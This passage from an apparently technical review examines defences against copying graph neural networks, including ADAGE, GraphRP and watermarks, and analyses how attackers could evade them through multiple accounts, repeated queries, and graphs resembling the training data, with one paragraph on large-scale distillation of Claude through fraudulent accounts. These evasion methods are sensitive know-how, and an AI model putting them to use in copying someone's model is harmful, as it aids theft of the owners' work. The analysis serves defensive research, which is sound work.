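The penalty starts near zero for every new account, including an attacker's. On ACM, even an attacker whose every query falls in a new community needs 90 queries to reach 30% coverage, and the service swaps fewer than 2% of answers until then. Summing the formula over the first 100 queries gives about half a swap in total, so the attacker would probably receive 100 correct labels, or 33 per class.

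This is hard to reconcile with the copy's 36.9% accuracy. By the same calculation, the service would replace at most about 76 of the attacker's 226 answers with a random class. A third of those would get their original class back by chance, so about 51 labels, or 22%, would be wrong. When Podhajski and colleagues flipped 10% of labels, copies lost only 2.4 points on average, so 22% is unlikely to reduce a copy almost to guessing. The experiment probably applied the final coverage to all 226 answers, as a service would if the attacker sent every query in one batch. At 75% coverage the service replaces more than 99% of answers, which is consistent with the copy's low accuracy.

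A thief can send the queries one at a time and stop early or discard the later answers. Results for image encoders show how this can help. With the defence on, a copy trained on 50,000 embeddings gave 35.7% accuracy on one task, while a copy trained on 100,000 gave only 12.0%.

The clearest case is CoauthorPhysics, where ADAGE also tracks 300 communities. The attack by Podhajski and colleagues, which chooses 100 varied nodes, produced a copy with 91.2% accuracy there. By the published formula, ADAGE would change less than one of those 100 labels. Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic co-wrote both the attack and defence papers, but neither paper tests the attack against ADAGE.

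In effect, ADAGE gives each account on ACM or CoauthorPhysics a quota of roughly 150 communities. An owner could tighten the quota by tracking fewer, larger communities. With 100 communities, the service would swap half of the answers once an account had covered 50, but an honest customer with varied questions would also reach that point sooner.

### Repeated queries and knowledge of the communities

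Xu and colleagues tried three ways of getting around ADAGE. In the simplest, the attacker sends each query many times and averages the replies. With up to 200 repeats, the copy of the ACM model hardly improved. It improved with 1,000, but with 2,000 the copy made from embeddings was still about 14 points less accurate than one made from an undefended service.

At high coverage, the correct answer is only slightly more common than each wrong one. With 70% coverage and three classes, the service swaps 98.2% of answers. Among 200 replies to the same query, the model's own class would appear about 69 times and each of the others about 65, a difference that random variation can easily hide. Among 2,000 replies, the counts would be about 691 and 655, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Repeating 226 queries 2,000 times each takes 452,000 queries, which would cost about $1,450 at Clarifai's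 price for image embeddings. That is too much to spend on copying a small model, but little for a valuable one.

When the API returns all the scores, an attacker can do better than averaging repeated replies. ADAGE swaps only two of the scores. If the model's scores are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, there are only three possible replies: the original; 0.25, 0.70, 0.05; and 0.05, 0.25, 0.70. Only the original is one swap away from both others, so an attacker who has received all three can identify it, even if the service swaps every answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the service could distort a repeated query in the same way each time, which would prevent both this attack and averaging. On an inductive service, though, the attacker might get a new reply by changing the query slightly.

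The second kind of attacker knows something about the communities and draws most queries from a single community to keep coverage low. The strongest version knows the target's training graph and all its communities. When it copied the ACM model from embeddings, the copy reached 55.2%, compared with 32.0% for an ordinary attacker and 87.3% with no defence. Weaker versions knew only their own graph and, in some cases, the number of communities or the algorithm that found them. None came close to the undefended result.

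This attacker avoids the noise but learns only one region. A better compromise would be to visit about 90 of the 300 communities and then keep asking within them. Coverage would stay at 30%, where the noise is weaker than the fixed noise that cost copies about a point, and the number of queries would be unlimited. Xu and colleagues did not test this. They do outline a finer measure that would count such queries, in which each community contributes

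$$u_i = 1 - e^{-\gamma q_i/|C_i|}$$

where $q_i$ is the number of the account's queries in community $i$, $|C_i|$ is the community's size and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the value approaches 1. The service would add these values up, giving more weight to large and densely linked communities. The measure would also penalise an honest customer who asks many questions in one place, whom the current version spares, and Xu and colleagues report no results for it.

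### Several accounts

An attacker can also divide the queries among accounts, since ADAGE measures each account separately. If three accounts send about 75 queries each, none can cover more than 25% of the ACM communities, and the service swaps fewer than 1% of their answers.

For embeddings, Xu and colleagues adopt a countermeasure from Dubiński and colleagues. The service gives each account its own secret transformation and applies it to every vector it sends that account. It might shuffle the order of the numbers, or multiply the vector by a matrix and add a constant (an affine transformation). If a node's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), one account might receive (0.8, 0.6) and another (2.2, 2.6). A customer can still train a classifier on the vectors from one account, because they have all changed in the same way. But an attacker who pools vectors from both accounts gets inconsistent training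 data.

On ACM, users mostly lose little accuracy. Shuffling lowered it by at most 0.3 points for every architecture. The affine transformation lowered it by 1.2 points for GAT users and 4.2 points for GIN users, although the GIN results varied by nearly five points between runs. Xu and colleagues describe all the losses as under 3%. Dubiński and colleagues also tried converting embeddings to strings of zeros and ones. This transformation was the hardest to undo and reduced users' accuracy the most, by 1.6 points on one task. Two departments of one company would also be unable to combine their embeddings unless they shared an account.

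To pool the vectors, an attacker sends the same nodes from two accounts and trains a small model to convert one account's vectors into the other's. Xu and colleagues found that a good conversion required about 80% of the attacker's graph, or about 726 nodes, far more than the 226 needed to steal the undefended model. They then measured attacks with more accounts on the ACM dataset, using embeddings, a GAT and the affine transformation.

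| Accounts | Time to convert the vectors (hours) | Accuracy of the copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 53.8 |
| 5 | 2.12 | 59.5 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 66.8 |
| 20 | 6.15 | 70.7 |

The 17-point improvement is large, although Xu and colleagues call it marginal. They argue that the attack is not worthwhile, because with 20 accounts it takes about 1,107 times as much computation as training a model from scratch. That ratio reflects how quickly the ACM model trains more than the strength of the defence, since it implies a training time of only 20 seconds. The graph foundation model GraphCLIP took 56 hours to train, and six hours of conversion would be about a tenth of that, although larger embeddings would probably take longer to convert.

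Dubiński and colleagues found the opposite trend for images. Accuracy on one task using a copied encoder fell from 39.6% with two accounts to 26.6% with six. They held the total at 100,000 queries, and each account used 10,000 of them for the conversion, so more accounts left fewer queries for training, and ten would have left none. An attacker who can make more queries as well as open more accounts does not face that limit.

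Labels have no such protection, because a service that secretly swapped "economics" and "biology" for one account would be useless to that customer. Xu and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities through a trusted third party, or making each customer's computer solve a puzzle that gets harder as the queries reveal more, but they test neither with ADAGE. For a service that returns classes or class scores, ADAGE therefore depends on how hard it is to open a third account.

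Large-scale copying of language models suggests that determined copiers can open far more than three accounts. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training material from its Claude models, in more than 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI write in a joint advisory of September 2026 that such companies deliberately spread their operations over several providers and platforms to avoid detection. These copiers had the resources of AI companies and wanted millions of answers, whereas someone who wants a hundred labels from a GNN needs very few accounts.

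### A record for every user

ADAGE needs a record of each account's past queries. Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, object that this requires costly infrastructure, makes ADAGE unusable for services that keep no record of past calls, and gives attackers time before the defence reacts. Their own defence, GraphRP, processes each input separately. They wrongly state that ADAGE blocks requests, when it only distorts answers. They did not compare the two methods experimentally.

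The objection about the window is consistent with the calculation for the first hundred answers. The objection about infrastructure is weaker. Xu and colleagues say that the service stores a single number per user, but their algorithm needs the set of communities the user has visited to tell a new community from an old one. For 300 communities, that set takes 300 bits, or 38 bytes. Keeping it current when several servers answer the same user at once is the harder engineering problem.

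The published algorithm also never removes a community from the record, so coverage can only rise. A customer who asks about ten papers a month, spread at random over ACM's 300 communities, would cover about 33% after a year and 55% after two. By then the customer would have sent 240 queries, and the service would be swapping nearly three quarters of the answers. A provider could clear the records every month to avoid this, but a thief would then get another hundred nearly clean answers each month from the same account.

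## GraphRP: distorting answers to graphs unlike the training data

ADAGE needs a record of every account's past queries, and an attacker can weaken it by opening more accounts. GraphRP, the defence by Wen and colleagues, examines each incoming graph on its own, without any record of past queries, and distorts the answer if the graph's shape is unlike those in the target model's training data. An attacker gains nothing by splitting queries among accounts. The method is for graph classification, so each query is a whole graph, such as a molecule. Like adaptive misinformation, it assumes that attackers send unfamiliar inputs and customers send familiar ones.

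### Describing a graph by its shape

For each molecule, the service computes a signature of 15 numbers. Four of them are the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the nodes' degrees (how many links each node has). Three more are the graph's diameter (the number of steps on the shortest path between the two nodes farthest apart), its density (the share of possible links that exist) and its average clustering coefficient (how often two neighbours of a node are linked to each other).

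The other eight are eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the graph's links:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

$A$ is the table of links, $D$ holds the degrees on its diagonal and $I$ is the identity matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. The eigenvalues of $L$ lie between 0 and 2 and reflect the overall shape of the graph. For example, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces. The service then scales the 15-number signature to length 1.

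The signature does not record what the nodes are. Replacing a carbon atom in benzene's ring with nitrogen gives pyridine, a different chemical, but the two have identical signatures if the graphs leave out hydrogen atoms.

### From signature to distortion

Before launch, the owner sorts the signatures of the training graphs into five clusters with the K-means algorithm and keeps the centres, called prototypes. The service measures how far a new graph's signature is from the nearest prototype and turns the distance into a gate between 0 and 1:

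$$\alpha(G) = \sigma\left(\gamma\left(\min_k \lVert z_G - c_k \rVert^2 - \tau\right)\right)$$

where $z_G$ is the signature, the $c_k$ are the prototypes, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma = 10$ sets how steeply the gate rises. The threshold $\tau$ starts at the 95th percentile of the training graphs' own distances, so that 5% of them lie beyond it, and training then adjusts it.

The gate controls how much of a learned vector the network adds to every node's embedding after each layer:

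$$\tilde H^{(l)} = H^{(l)} + \alpha(G)\,\lambda\tanh(\delta^{(l)})$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds the ordinary embeddings after layer $l$, $\delta^{(l)}$ is the learned vector, and $\lambda$ limits its size because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. The network's original weights don't change. Adapting a finished model by adding learned inputs or shifts is called model reprogramming, and is usually done to give the model a new task.

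In this example, the service's nearest prototype is the signature of a six-atom ring. The ring's eigenvalues are 2, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with two zeros added to make eight. Its degree statistics are 2, 2, 2 and 0, its diameter is 3, its clustering is 0 and its density is 0.4. The table compares the ring with a six-atom chain, which an honest chemist might send, and with six nodes all linked to one another, which is not a graph a chemist would send. The threshold of 0.2 is invented.

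| Graph | Squared distance from the prototype | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of six | 0 | 0.12 |
| Chain of six | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Six nodes, all linked | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Suppose the full-strength shift is (0.4, −0.3), an atom's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), and the model picks the class with the larger number. For the ring, the embedding becomes (0.65, 0.76), so the answer stays the same. For the fully linked graph, it becomes (0.95, 0.54), so the answer changes.

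In this example even a perfectly typical graph gets 12% of the distortion. With $\gamma = 10$, the gate can fall below 5% only if the threshold is above 0.29. That is a large distance for signatures of length 1, since a ring and a fully linked graph are only 0.40 apart. Unless the software rescales the features first, the published settings make the distortion increase fairly gradually with distance rather than switch on at the threshold.

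### Training the distortion

The owner trains the distortion with a loss made of three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{struct}}$$

The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ balance the loss terms. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the owner's private training graphs, and it keeps honest customers' answers correct. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{struct}}$ is the average squared distance from each training graph to its nearest prototype. It affects only the prototypes, which have their own update step.

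The middle part uses a set of unfamiliar graphs that the owner collects to stand in for the attacker's queries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = \mathbb{E}_{G}\left[\max\left(0,\ \mu - D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(G)\,\Vert\,\tilde f(G)\big)\right)\right]$$

where $f$ is the original model, $\tilde f$ is the distorted one, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. Suppose that the margin $\mu$ is 0.5 and the original scores are 90% and 10%. Distorted scores of 50% and 50% give a divergence of 0.37, so training still pushes for more distortion. Scores of 30% and 70% give 0.79, and the pressure stops.

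GraphRP always gives the same answer to the same graph, so an attacker can't remove the distortion by repeating a query and averaging the replies, as they could with random noise. Wen and colleagues varied the query budget from half to five times the standard number on NCI1, a collection of chemical compounds. Copies of the undefended model kept improving as the budget grew, while copies of the protected one stayed at about 55% accuracy.

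### How much worse the copies get

In the tests, the attacker used Knockoff Nets, which queries the target with a pool of available inputs and trains a copy on the answers. The target returned class scores, and the attacker could send ten queries for every graph in the target's training set. For MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules classified by whether they cause mutations, this is about 1,500 queries if the owner trained on 80% of the molecules.

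Wen and colleagues compared GraphRP with five defences built for image models: adaptive misinformation, gradient redirection, random perturbation, prediction poisoning and MeCo. Random perturbation adds noise to the scores. Prediction poisoning searches at every query for the change that most misleads a copy's training. MeCo trains the target in advance to resist attackers who use synthetic queries. Zhenyi Wang, who co-wrote the GraphRP paper, also led the work on MeCo. The table gives the accuracy of GraphSAGE copies in percent.

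| Defence | MUTAG | ENZYMES | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 56.1 | 63.5 |
| Random perturbation | 73.4 | 52.7 | 60.3 |
| Prediction poisoning | 74.2 | 52.2 | 60.3 |
| Gradient redirection | 73.5 | 52.0 | 59.5 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 72.2 | 51.4 | 61.0 |
| MeCo | 71.2 | 48.2 | 58.6 |
| GraphRP | 60.3 | 36.4 | 52.1 |
| Always guessing one class | 66.5 | 17 | 50 |

The last row is not from the paper. MUTAG has 125 molecules in one class and 63 in the other, according to the tutorial page *MUTAG Dataset*, so a program that always predicted the larger class would be right 66.5% of the time. The copy made under GraphRP is less accurate than that. On NCI1, which has two classes of equal size according to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of methods for comparing molecules, the copy is barely better than random guessing. On ENZYMES, which has six classes, the copy is still about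 twice as accurate as guessing.

However, GraphSAGE is the weakest of the three copy architectures in these tests. Even without a defence, its MUTAG copy scored 18 points below the target. A sensible attacker would try several architectures and keep the best copies, which are much better than GraphSAGE's.

| Dataset | Best copy, no defence (%) | Best copy, MeCo (%) | Best copy, GraphRP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
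| MUTAG | 93.4 | 82.3 | 78.2 |
| ENZYMES | 68.5 | 61.9 | 57.5 |
| NCI1 | 82.0 | 73.6 | 68.2 |

Against the best copies, GraphRP's lead over MeCo shrinks to four or five points. With GraphRP, the MUTAG copy is 12 points better than guessing, compared with 27 without a defence, so GraphRP removes a little over half of the copy's advantage over guessing. That is still the largest effect of any defence in the comparison. Its size is uncertain because Wen and colleagues report no variation between runs and MUTAG is tiny. If the test set holds a fifth of the molecules, each molecule accounts for 2.6 points.

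Returning only hard labels lowered the GraphSAGE copy's score on MUTAG a little further, to 57.2%, and MeCo came much closer, at 61.4%. Results on two larger datasets were mixed. On COLLAB, a collection of social networks, the copy's score fell only from 69.8% to 62.5%. On MolHIV, which has about 41,000 molecules, it fell from 79.2% to 58.4%, but the undefended copy scored eight points higher than the model it was copying. Only about 3.5% of the MolHIV molecules are active, so always answering "inactive" would be about 96% accurate. The MolHIV figures therefore probably use a measure other than accuracy, such as AUROC (explained below), for which guessing scores 50%.

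### What honest customers lose

Customers in these tests send graphs from the same dataset as the training data. Their accuracy under GraphRP was as follows.

| Dataset | No defence (%) | GraphRP (%) | Loss (points) | Best of the other five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 94.5 | 93.2 | 1.3 | 93.4 |
| ENZYMES | 66.3 | 64.7 | 1.6 | 64.7 |
| NCI1 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 3.0 | 81.3 |
| PROTEINS | 80.1 | 78.9 | 1.3 | 79.2 |

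Wen and colleagues write that users lose less than 2% in performance with GraphRP, but they illustrate this with a chart of NCI1, the one dataset where their own results show a three-point loss. Users lose about as much with the other defences, so GraphRP's advantage is that it does more harm to copied models.

GraphRP also distorts the scores for customers who use them. On MUTAG, the absolute changes in the two class scores add up to 0.24 on average, so each score typically moves by 12 percentage points. On NCI1, each moves by about four. A chemist who tests only the highest-scoring molecules could end up with a different shortlist even when every label is correct. Four of the five rival defences did worse, with total changes of 1.0, and MeCo also changed the scores more than GraphRP did on all four datasets.

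The gate separates attack graphs from honest ones with an AUROC above 0.91 and a false-alarm rate below 6%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random attack graph gets a higher gate value than a random honest graph, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The starting threshold alone would give a similar false-alarm rate, since it puts 5% of the training graphs on the wrong side. Wen and colleagues do not report what share of attack graphs the gate catches. If the distances in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the gate would catch about 63% of attack graphs at an AUROC of 0.91 and a false-alarm rate of 6%.

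GraphRP adds little computing time. In the timing test, the undefended service took 52.3 seconds and the service protected by GraphRP took 56.4 seconds, which is 7.9% longer. Adaptive misinformation took 115.6 seconds and prediction poisoning took 432.2. The time needed to compute all the eigenvalues of a graph grows with the cube of its number of nodes, but this hardly matters for molecules with a few dozen atoms. For larger graphs, the service computes only a few eigenvalues, using a faster approximate method.

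### Attackers who imitate the training data

An attacker can try to get past a gate that depends on a graph's shape by sending graphs of the right shape. Wen and colleagues simulated this with a generator that learned to match the structural statistics of the honest data. On MUTAG, this raised the GraphSAGE copy's accuracy only from 60.3% to 61.5%, and from 57.2% to 58.8% with hard labels. They conclude that the eigenvalues are hard to forge without the private training graphs. Removing the eigenvalues from the signature raised the ordinary copy's accuracy to 68.5%, whereas removing the degrees made little difference, so the defence seems to depend mostly on the eigenvalues.

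A second set of results in the same paper contradicts the first. The imitating attacker's GraphSAGE copy scores 52.2% without knowledge of the target's architecture and 57.3% with it, both lower than the 60.3% for an attacker who does not imitate. If imitation makes the copy worse, it is a poor test of a defence. The hard-label and soft-label rows also appear to be swapped. The generator is an odd choice too, because it builds on GraphGAN, a 2018 method for learning representations of nodes within a graph, and an attacker who wants realistic molecules could use real ones.

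The paper also tests an attacker who has obtained 10% of the private data and mixes it into the queries. On MUTAG, this raised the copy's score from 60.3% to 63.6% with the defence and from 76.5% to 81.7% without it. Most of this attacker's training data was still distorted answers. An attacker who knows which molecules came from the leak could discard the rest or give them less weight, but nobody has tested this.

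Changing the copy's architecture helped the attacker less than one might expect from the earlier results. A Graph Transformer, a more powerful type of model than GraphSAGE, reached 82.4% when copying the undefended MUTAG model and 64.1% when GraphRP defended it.

### A guarantee that cannot be positive

Wen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much worse the copy must be than the target on honest customers' graphs. Written with $Q$ for the copy's loss minus the target's loss on those graphs, it is

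$$Q \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(G)^2\,\tilde\delta^{\top} I_h(G)\,\tilde\delta\right] - 2M \cdot \text{TV}$$

The expression in brackets, written $d(G)$ from here on, approximates the divergence between the true and distorted answers to a graph. Here $\tilde\delta$ is the full-strength shift, and $I_h(G)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's probabilities change when the embedding shifts. $M$ is the largest possible loss on any graph, which the proof assumes is finite. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the attacker's graphs and honest users' graphs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

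The subtracted term grows as the attacker's graphs become less like the honest ones. The gate distorts answers only when the graphs are unlike the training data, so anything that makes the first term large also makes the subtracted term large.

The loss cannot exceed $M$, so $d(G)$ cannot either, and the bound is at most $M - 2M \cdot \text{TV}$. This is positive only if TV is below one half. The gate's own results rule that out. At any threshold, the share of attack graphs that a detector catches can exceed the share of honest graphs it flags by at most TV. Taken over all thresholds, this means that

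$$\text{AUROC} \leq 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})^2$$

An AUROC of 0.91 therefore requires a TV of at least 0.576. The lower bound is then at most $M - 1.15M = -0.15M$. A negative lower bound guarantees nothing, because the copy could still be as good as the target.

A less accurate gate would not rescue the theorem. Because $d(G)$ always lies between 0 and $M$, its average over the attacker's graphs can exceed its average over honest graphs by at most $M \cdot \text{TV}$. Putting this into the bound gives

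$$\text{bound} \ \leq\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{honest}}[d(G)] - M \cdot \text{TV}$$

The bound is positive only if honest customers' answers are distorted by more than $M \cdot \text{TV}$ on average. A gate that separates the two groups well keeps that average close to zero while TV is large, so the bound is negative.

The factor of 2 in the theorem is unnecessary, because a loss is never negative and a single $M$ would do. Even then, the bound could guarantee at most $\mathbb{E}_{\text{honest}}[d(G)]$, the average damage to honest customers' own answers. This is because the proof assumes a copy that perfectly reproduces the service's answers to the attacker's queries, and does not rule out that such a copy is also right on familiar graphs, as the service is. In the experiments the copies did get worse on familiar graphs, presumably because they had learned only from distorted answers. That is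 evidence for the defence, but the theorem does not explain it.

### Who sends unfamiliar graphs?

Whether GraphRP works on a real service depends mainly on how much the attacker's graphs differ from the training data. Wen and colleagues do not name the graphs that their simulated attacker sent, so it is hard to judge how different they were. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending image models, calls the assumption that attackers lack similar data increasingly unreliable, because owners now train on varied public data that attackers can match.

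Attackers also have a reason to look for such data. According to *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), copying a model by training on its answers succeeds only if the queries come from a source close to the target's training data, though the paper's own method avoids this by generating queries. An attacker who uses such a source will tend to send graphs that the gate lets through.

Chemistry data similar to the training data is easy to find. *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020) offers more than 120 public graph datasets, and GraphRP's test data comes largely from there. The collection includes NCI1, a set of compounds screened against lung cancer cells, and NCI109, a set screened against ovarian cancer cells. Someone who wanted to copy a service trained on NCI1 could query it with NCI109, and a gate that checks only the shape of molecules would be unlikely to react.

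Experiments with images show that an attacker's queries are harder to detect when they resemble the owner's data. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) trained a filter to tell the owner's images from the general photographs an attacker might send. For models that recognise traffic signs or classify retina scans, it caught 99% of the attacker's images and let through 99% of legitimate clients' images. For a model trained on Caltech, a set of images of everyday objects that resembles the attacker's photographs, it caught 63% of the attacker's images and let through only 56% of legitimate ones. Three other detectors, set to let through 95% of legitimate images, caught 13% or less of the attacker's. Atli and colleagues conclude that no filter of this kind can work against an attacker with enough data like the owner's, because the attacker's queries then look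 like any client's.

The same results suggest that GraphRP would be most useful for a service trained on an unusual family of compounds that nobody else has published. Such a service would resemble the traffic-sign model, because an attacker would have trouble finding graphs similar enough to the training data to get undistorted answers. A general toxicity predictor would be more like the Caltech model, so GraphRP would probably protect it less.

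Results for adaptive misinformation also suggest that the attacker's data matters more than the method. The defence lowered honest users' accuracy by about one to four points in Wen and colleagues' tests, but by much more in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, where attackers queried the same graph as everyone else. The tasks also differ, so the attacker's data may not explain the whole gap.

The premise also assumes that honest customers send familiar graphs, which is doubtful for chemists. They often want predictions about new compounds and have little use for predictions about compounds that resemble those already measured. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Explore* that deployed graph models inevitably receive inputs from new or shifted sources, and that a standard GNN can then be wrong with high confidence. They want to warn users in such cases, whereas GraphRP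 would deliberately make the answer worse.

A molecule's scaffold is its core, without its side groups. The closest available evidence on new scaffolds comes from *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), which tests whether a model's uncertainty reveals that a molecule's scaffold was absent from the training data. On BACE, a set of molecules tested against an enzyme, four measures of uncertainty had AUROCs from 0.41 to 0.68. On another set, CDK2, the model's own uncertainty estimate had an AUROC of 0.60. These measures barely distinguished new scaffolds from familiar ones, and some gave lower uncertainty for the new ones. In *From Subtle to Significant* (2026), simple detectors that compare graph structure did no better at telling whole datasets apart. With training data from PTC-MR, another small set of molecules, they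 identified MUTAG molecules as foreign with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.54. Detectors designed for the purpose should do better, and GraphRP's gate is a different measure from all of these.

If GraphRP's gate reacts to new scaffolds, the chemist receives distorted answers about the molecules that matter most. If it doesn't, it probably won't react to an attacker who sends real molecules from a public database either. The most favourable evidence is from MolHIV, where the protected model's performance fell by only 0.25 points. The dataset's standard test set consists of molecules with scaffolds absent from the training set, so if Wen and colleagues used it, the gate mostly didn't react to new scaffolds. They could settle this by reporting the gate's values separately for new scaffolds and public molecules.

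### Distorting, refusing or admitting doubt

A simpler defence for a provider with a working gate would be to refuse to answer when the gate is high, or to return equal scores for every class. Wen and colleagues write that GraphRP leaves attackers with less accurate copies and gives honest users more accurate answers than either alternative, but they give no figures.

GraphRP plausibly harms copies more than refusing to answer or returning equal scores does. An attacker who receives a refusal or equal scores can infer that the graph was too unusual, try others, and train only on the useful replies. GraphRP's distorted replies are hard to filter out because their confidence levels resemble those of real predictions.

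The same quality makes GraphRP worse for a customer whom the gate misjudges. After a refusal, or scores of 50% and 50%, a chemist knows to test the molecule in the laboratory. Under GraphRP, the chemist gets a confident but deliberately misleading answer. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, a customer who submits 1,000 ordinary molecules would get about 60 strongly distorted answers, with nothing in the reply to show which ones.

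## Proving ownership with watermarks and fingerprints

The defences described so far try to stop a thief from getting a good copy. An owner can instead allow the copying and prepare evidence that will later show where the copy came from. Every customer then gets the model's real answers, and nobody has to guess which accounts belong to thieves. One kind of evidence is a watermark, a secret response that the owner trains into the target, such as a wrong answer to an input that nobody else would send. Another is a fingerprint, a test of behaviour the target already has, such as its particular answers to hard cases. In both cases, the owner queries the suspect model and compares its answers with the target's. The test works only if copies pass it and independently trained models fail.

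### Planting a mark and checking for it

BackdoorWM, which Jing Xu, Stefanos Koffas and others published in 2023, is a typical graph watermark. In the version that *CITED* uses as a baseline, an owner training a model on Cora would pick 5% of the papers, about 135, and overwrite 20 of the 1,433 word entries in each with a secret pattern. The owner gives all of these papers the same label, whatever their subject, and trains the model on them along with the ordinary papers. The model learns to classify ordinary papers by subject and to label papers with the pattern as, say, economics.

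To test a suspect model, the owner adds the pattern to some papers, submits them as queries and counts how many the model classifies as economics. A model with seven classes that wasn't copied from the owner's should choose economics about one time in seven. If its answers to 20 marked papers were independent, the chance of ten or more matches would be less than 2 in 10,000. But the papers all carry the same pattern, so a model that misclassifies one as economics may misclassify them all, and the real risk of a false match could be much higher.

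### The price for users

Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks and one fingerprint, Integrity, which was designed to check whether a hosted model has been altered. The table gives medians over the seven graphs with high homophily. The spread is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results.

| Method | What the owner plants | Accuracy loss (points) | Spread of the loss (points) | Mark found in the target (%) |
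|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomWM | A random graph with chosen labels | 3.9 | 6.2 | 72 |
| BackdoorWM | A feature pattern tied to one label | 3.3 | 2.9 | 100 |
| ImperceptibleWM | Slight changes to the inputs | 1.7 | 6.3 | 100 |
| SurviveWM | Random nodes and labels, trained to blend in with ordinary data | 0.1 | 18.2 | 22 |
| Integrity | Nothing | 1.9 | 3.2 | 67 |

Integrity does not change the model, so its loss of 1.9 points probably reflects differences between training runs. Differences of a point or two between the watermarks therefore mean little. SurviveWM's median loss is tiny, but its losses are large on some graphs, and on most graphs the owner could not reliably detect the watermark even in the original model.

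Results also depend on who reimplemented the method. In a separate comparison on ENZYMES, a service watermarked with SurviveWM had 10% to 18% accuracy, about the same as guessing among the six classes.

Watermarks have little effect on the quality of a copied model, and they are not designed to reduce it. On Cora, MEA0 copies of the four watermarked targets agreed with them on 91.7% to 92.9% of test nodes. The copy of the undefended target reached 92.4%, with a larger query budget.

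### Marks that disappear in the copy

Zhao and colleagues then looked for each watermark in the copies. On the Computers graph, all four watermarks verified perfectly on the target model, but verification was less successful on the copies.

| Watermark | Found in the target (%) | Found in the copies (%) | Median fidelity of the copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 100 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| RandomWM | 100 | 14.7 | 85.3 |
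| SurviveWM | 100 | 10.0 | 74.6 |
| ImperceptibleWM | 100 | 0.0 | 84.3 |

Computers has ten classes, so a model unrelated to the target would match a random label about 10% of the time. SurviveWM's mark is therefore gone, and RandomWM's nearly so. The undefended target was unstable on this graph, but the results on Cora were similar. SurviveWM and RandomWM scored around 14% on most copies there, which is chance level for seven classes. SurviveWM is named for its reported ability to survive extraction, but when Zhao and colleagues repeated the test in a set-up like the original one, extraction still weakened the evidence of ownership.

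BackdoorWM did better, but its average is misleading because an owner would have complete evidence against some thieves and none against others. On Cora, the reported means and standard deviations are possible only if every run scored either 0% or 100%, which is expected when all the marked nodes carry the same pattern. The mark was absent from every copy made by two of Wu's attacks and present in six of the nine copies made by data-free attacks, perhaps because generated graphs sometimes contain parts of the pattern. On RomanEmpire, where chance is 5.6%, BackdoorWM's rate stayed between 0% and 5.9% for every query budget and output type.

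Integrity's fingerprint matched the copies on 48% of its test queries for the Computers dataset and 51% for Photo. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often a model that was not copied would match.

### Why a faithful copy can miss the secret

A copy learns only from the answers to the attacker's queries, and those queries don't contain the secret. In the four-paper example, suppose that each paper has a third feature, a trigger word that no real paper contains. When the surrogate trains, each step changes the weight that links feature $j$ to class $c$ in proportion to

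$$x_j\,\big(f(v)_c - g(v)_c\big)$$

where $x_j$ is the value of the feature. The trigger word is absent from every query, so $x_j$ is always zero and its weight never moves.

If the owner's model gives the trigger a weight of 10 towards economics, a biology paper with the trigger scores 3 for biology and 10 for economics, leaving aside the effect of its neighbours. The copy's weight for the trigger is still near zero, so it scores the paper 3 to 0 for biology. The two models disagree on every marked paper, although they agree on every ordinary one. BackdoorWM's real trigger combines ordinary words, so the copy learns a weight for each of them, but those weights reflect what the words indicate in ordinary papers.

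A service that returns only the top class keeps every label on the benchmark's marked nodes, but this does not show that a mark has survived, because any model, even a stolen one, would pass the same test on its own answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that a marker preserved in this way does not establish ownership. Evidence of copying must be a feature that the target and the copy share and other models lack.

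### CITED: a signature from the decision boundary

Two papers from February 2026 propose ownership tests meant to still work on an extracted copy of a model. *CITED* uses the model's ordinary answers near its decision boundary, where the choice between classes is close. Independently trained models agree on easy cases because they get them right, so their answers to close cases should reveal more about where a model came from.

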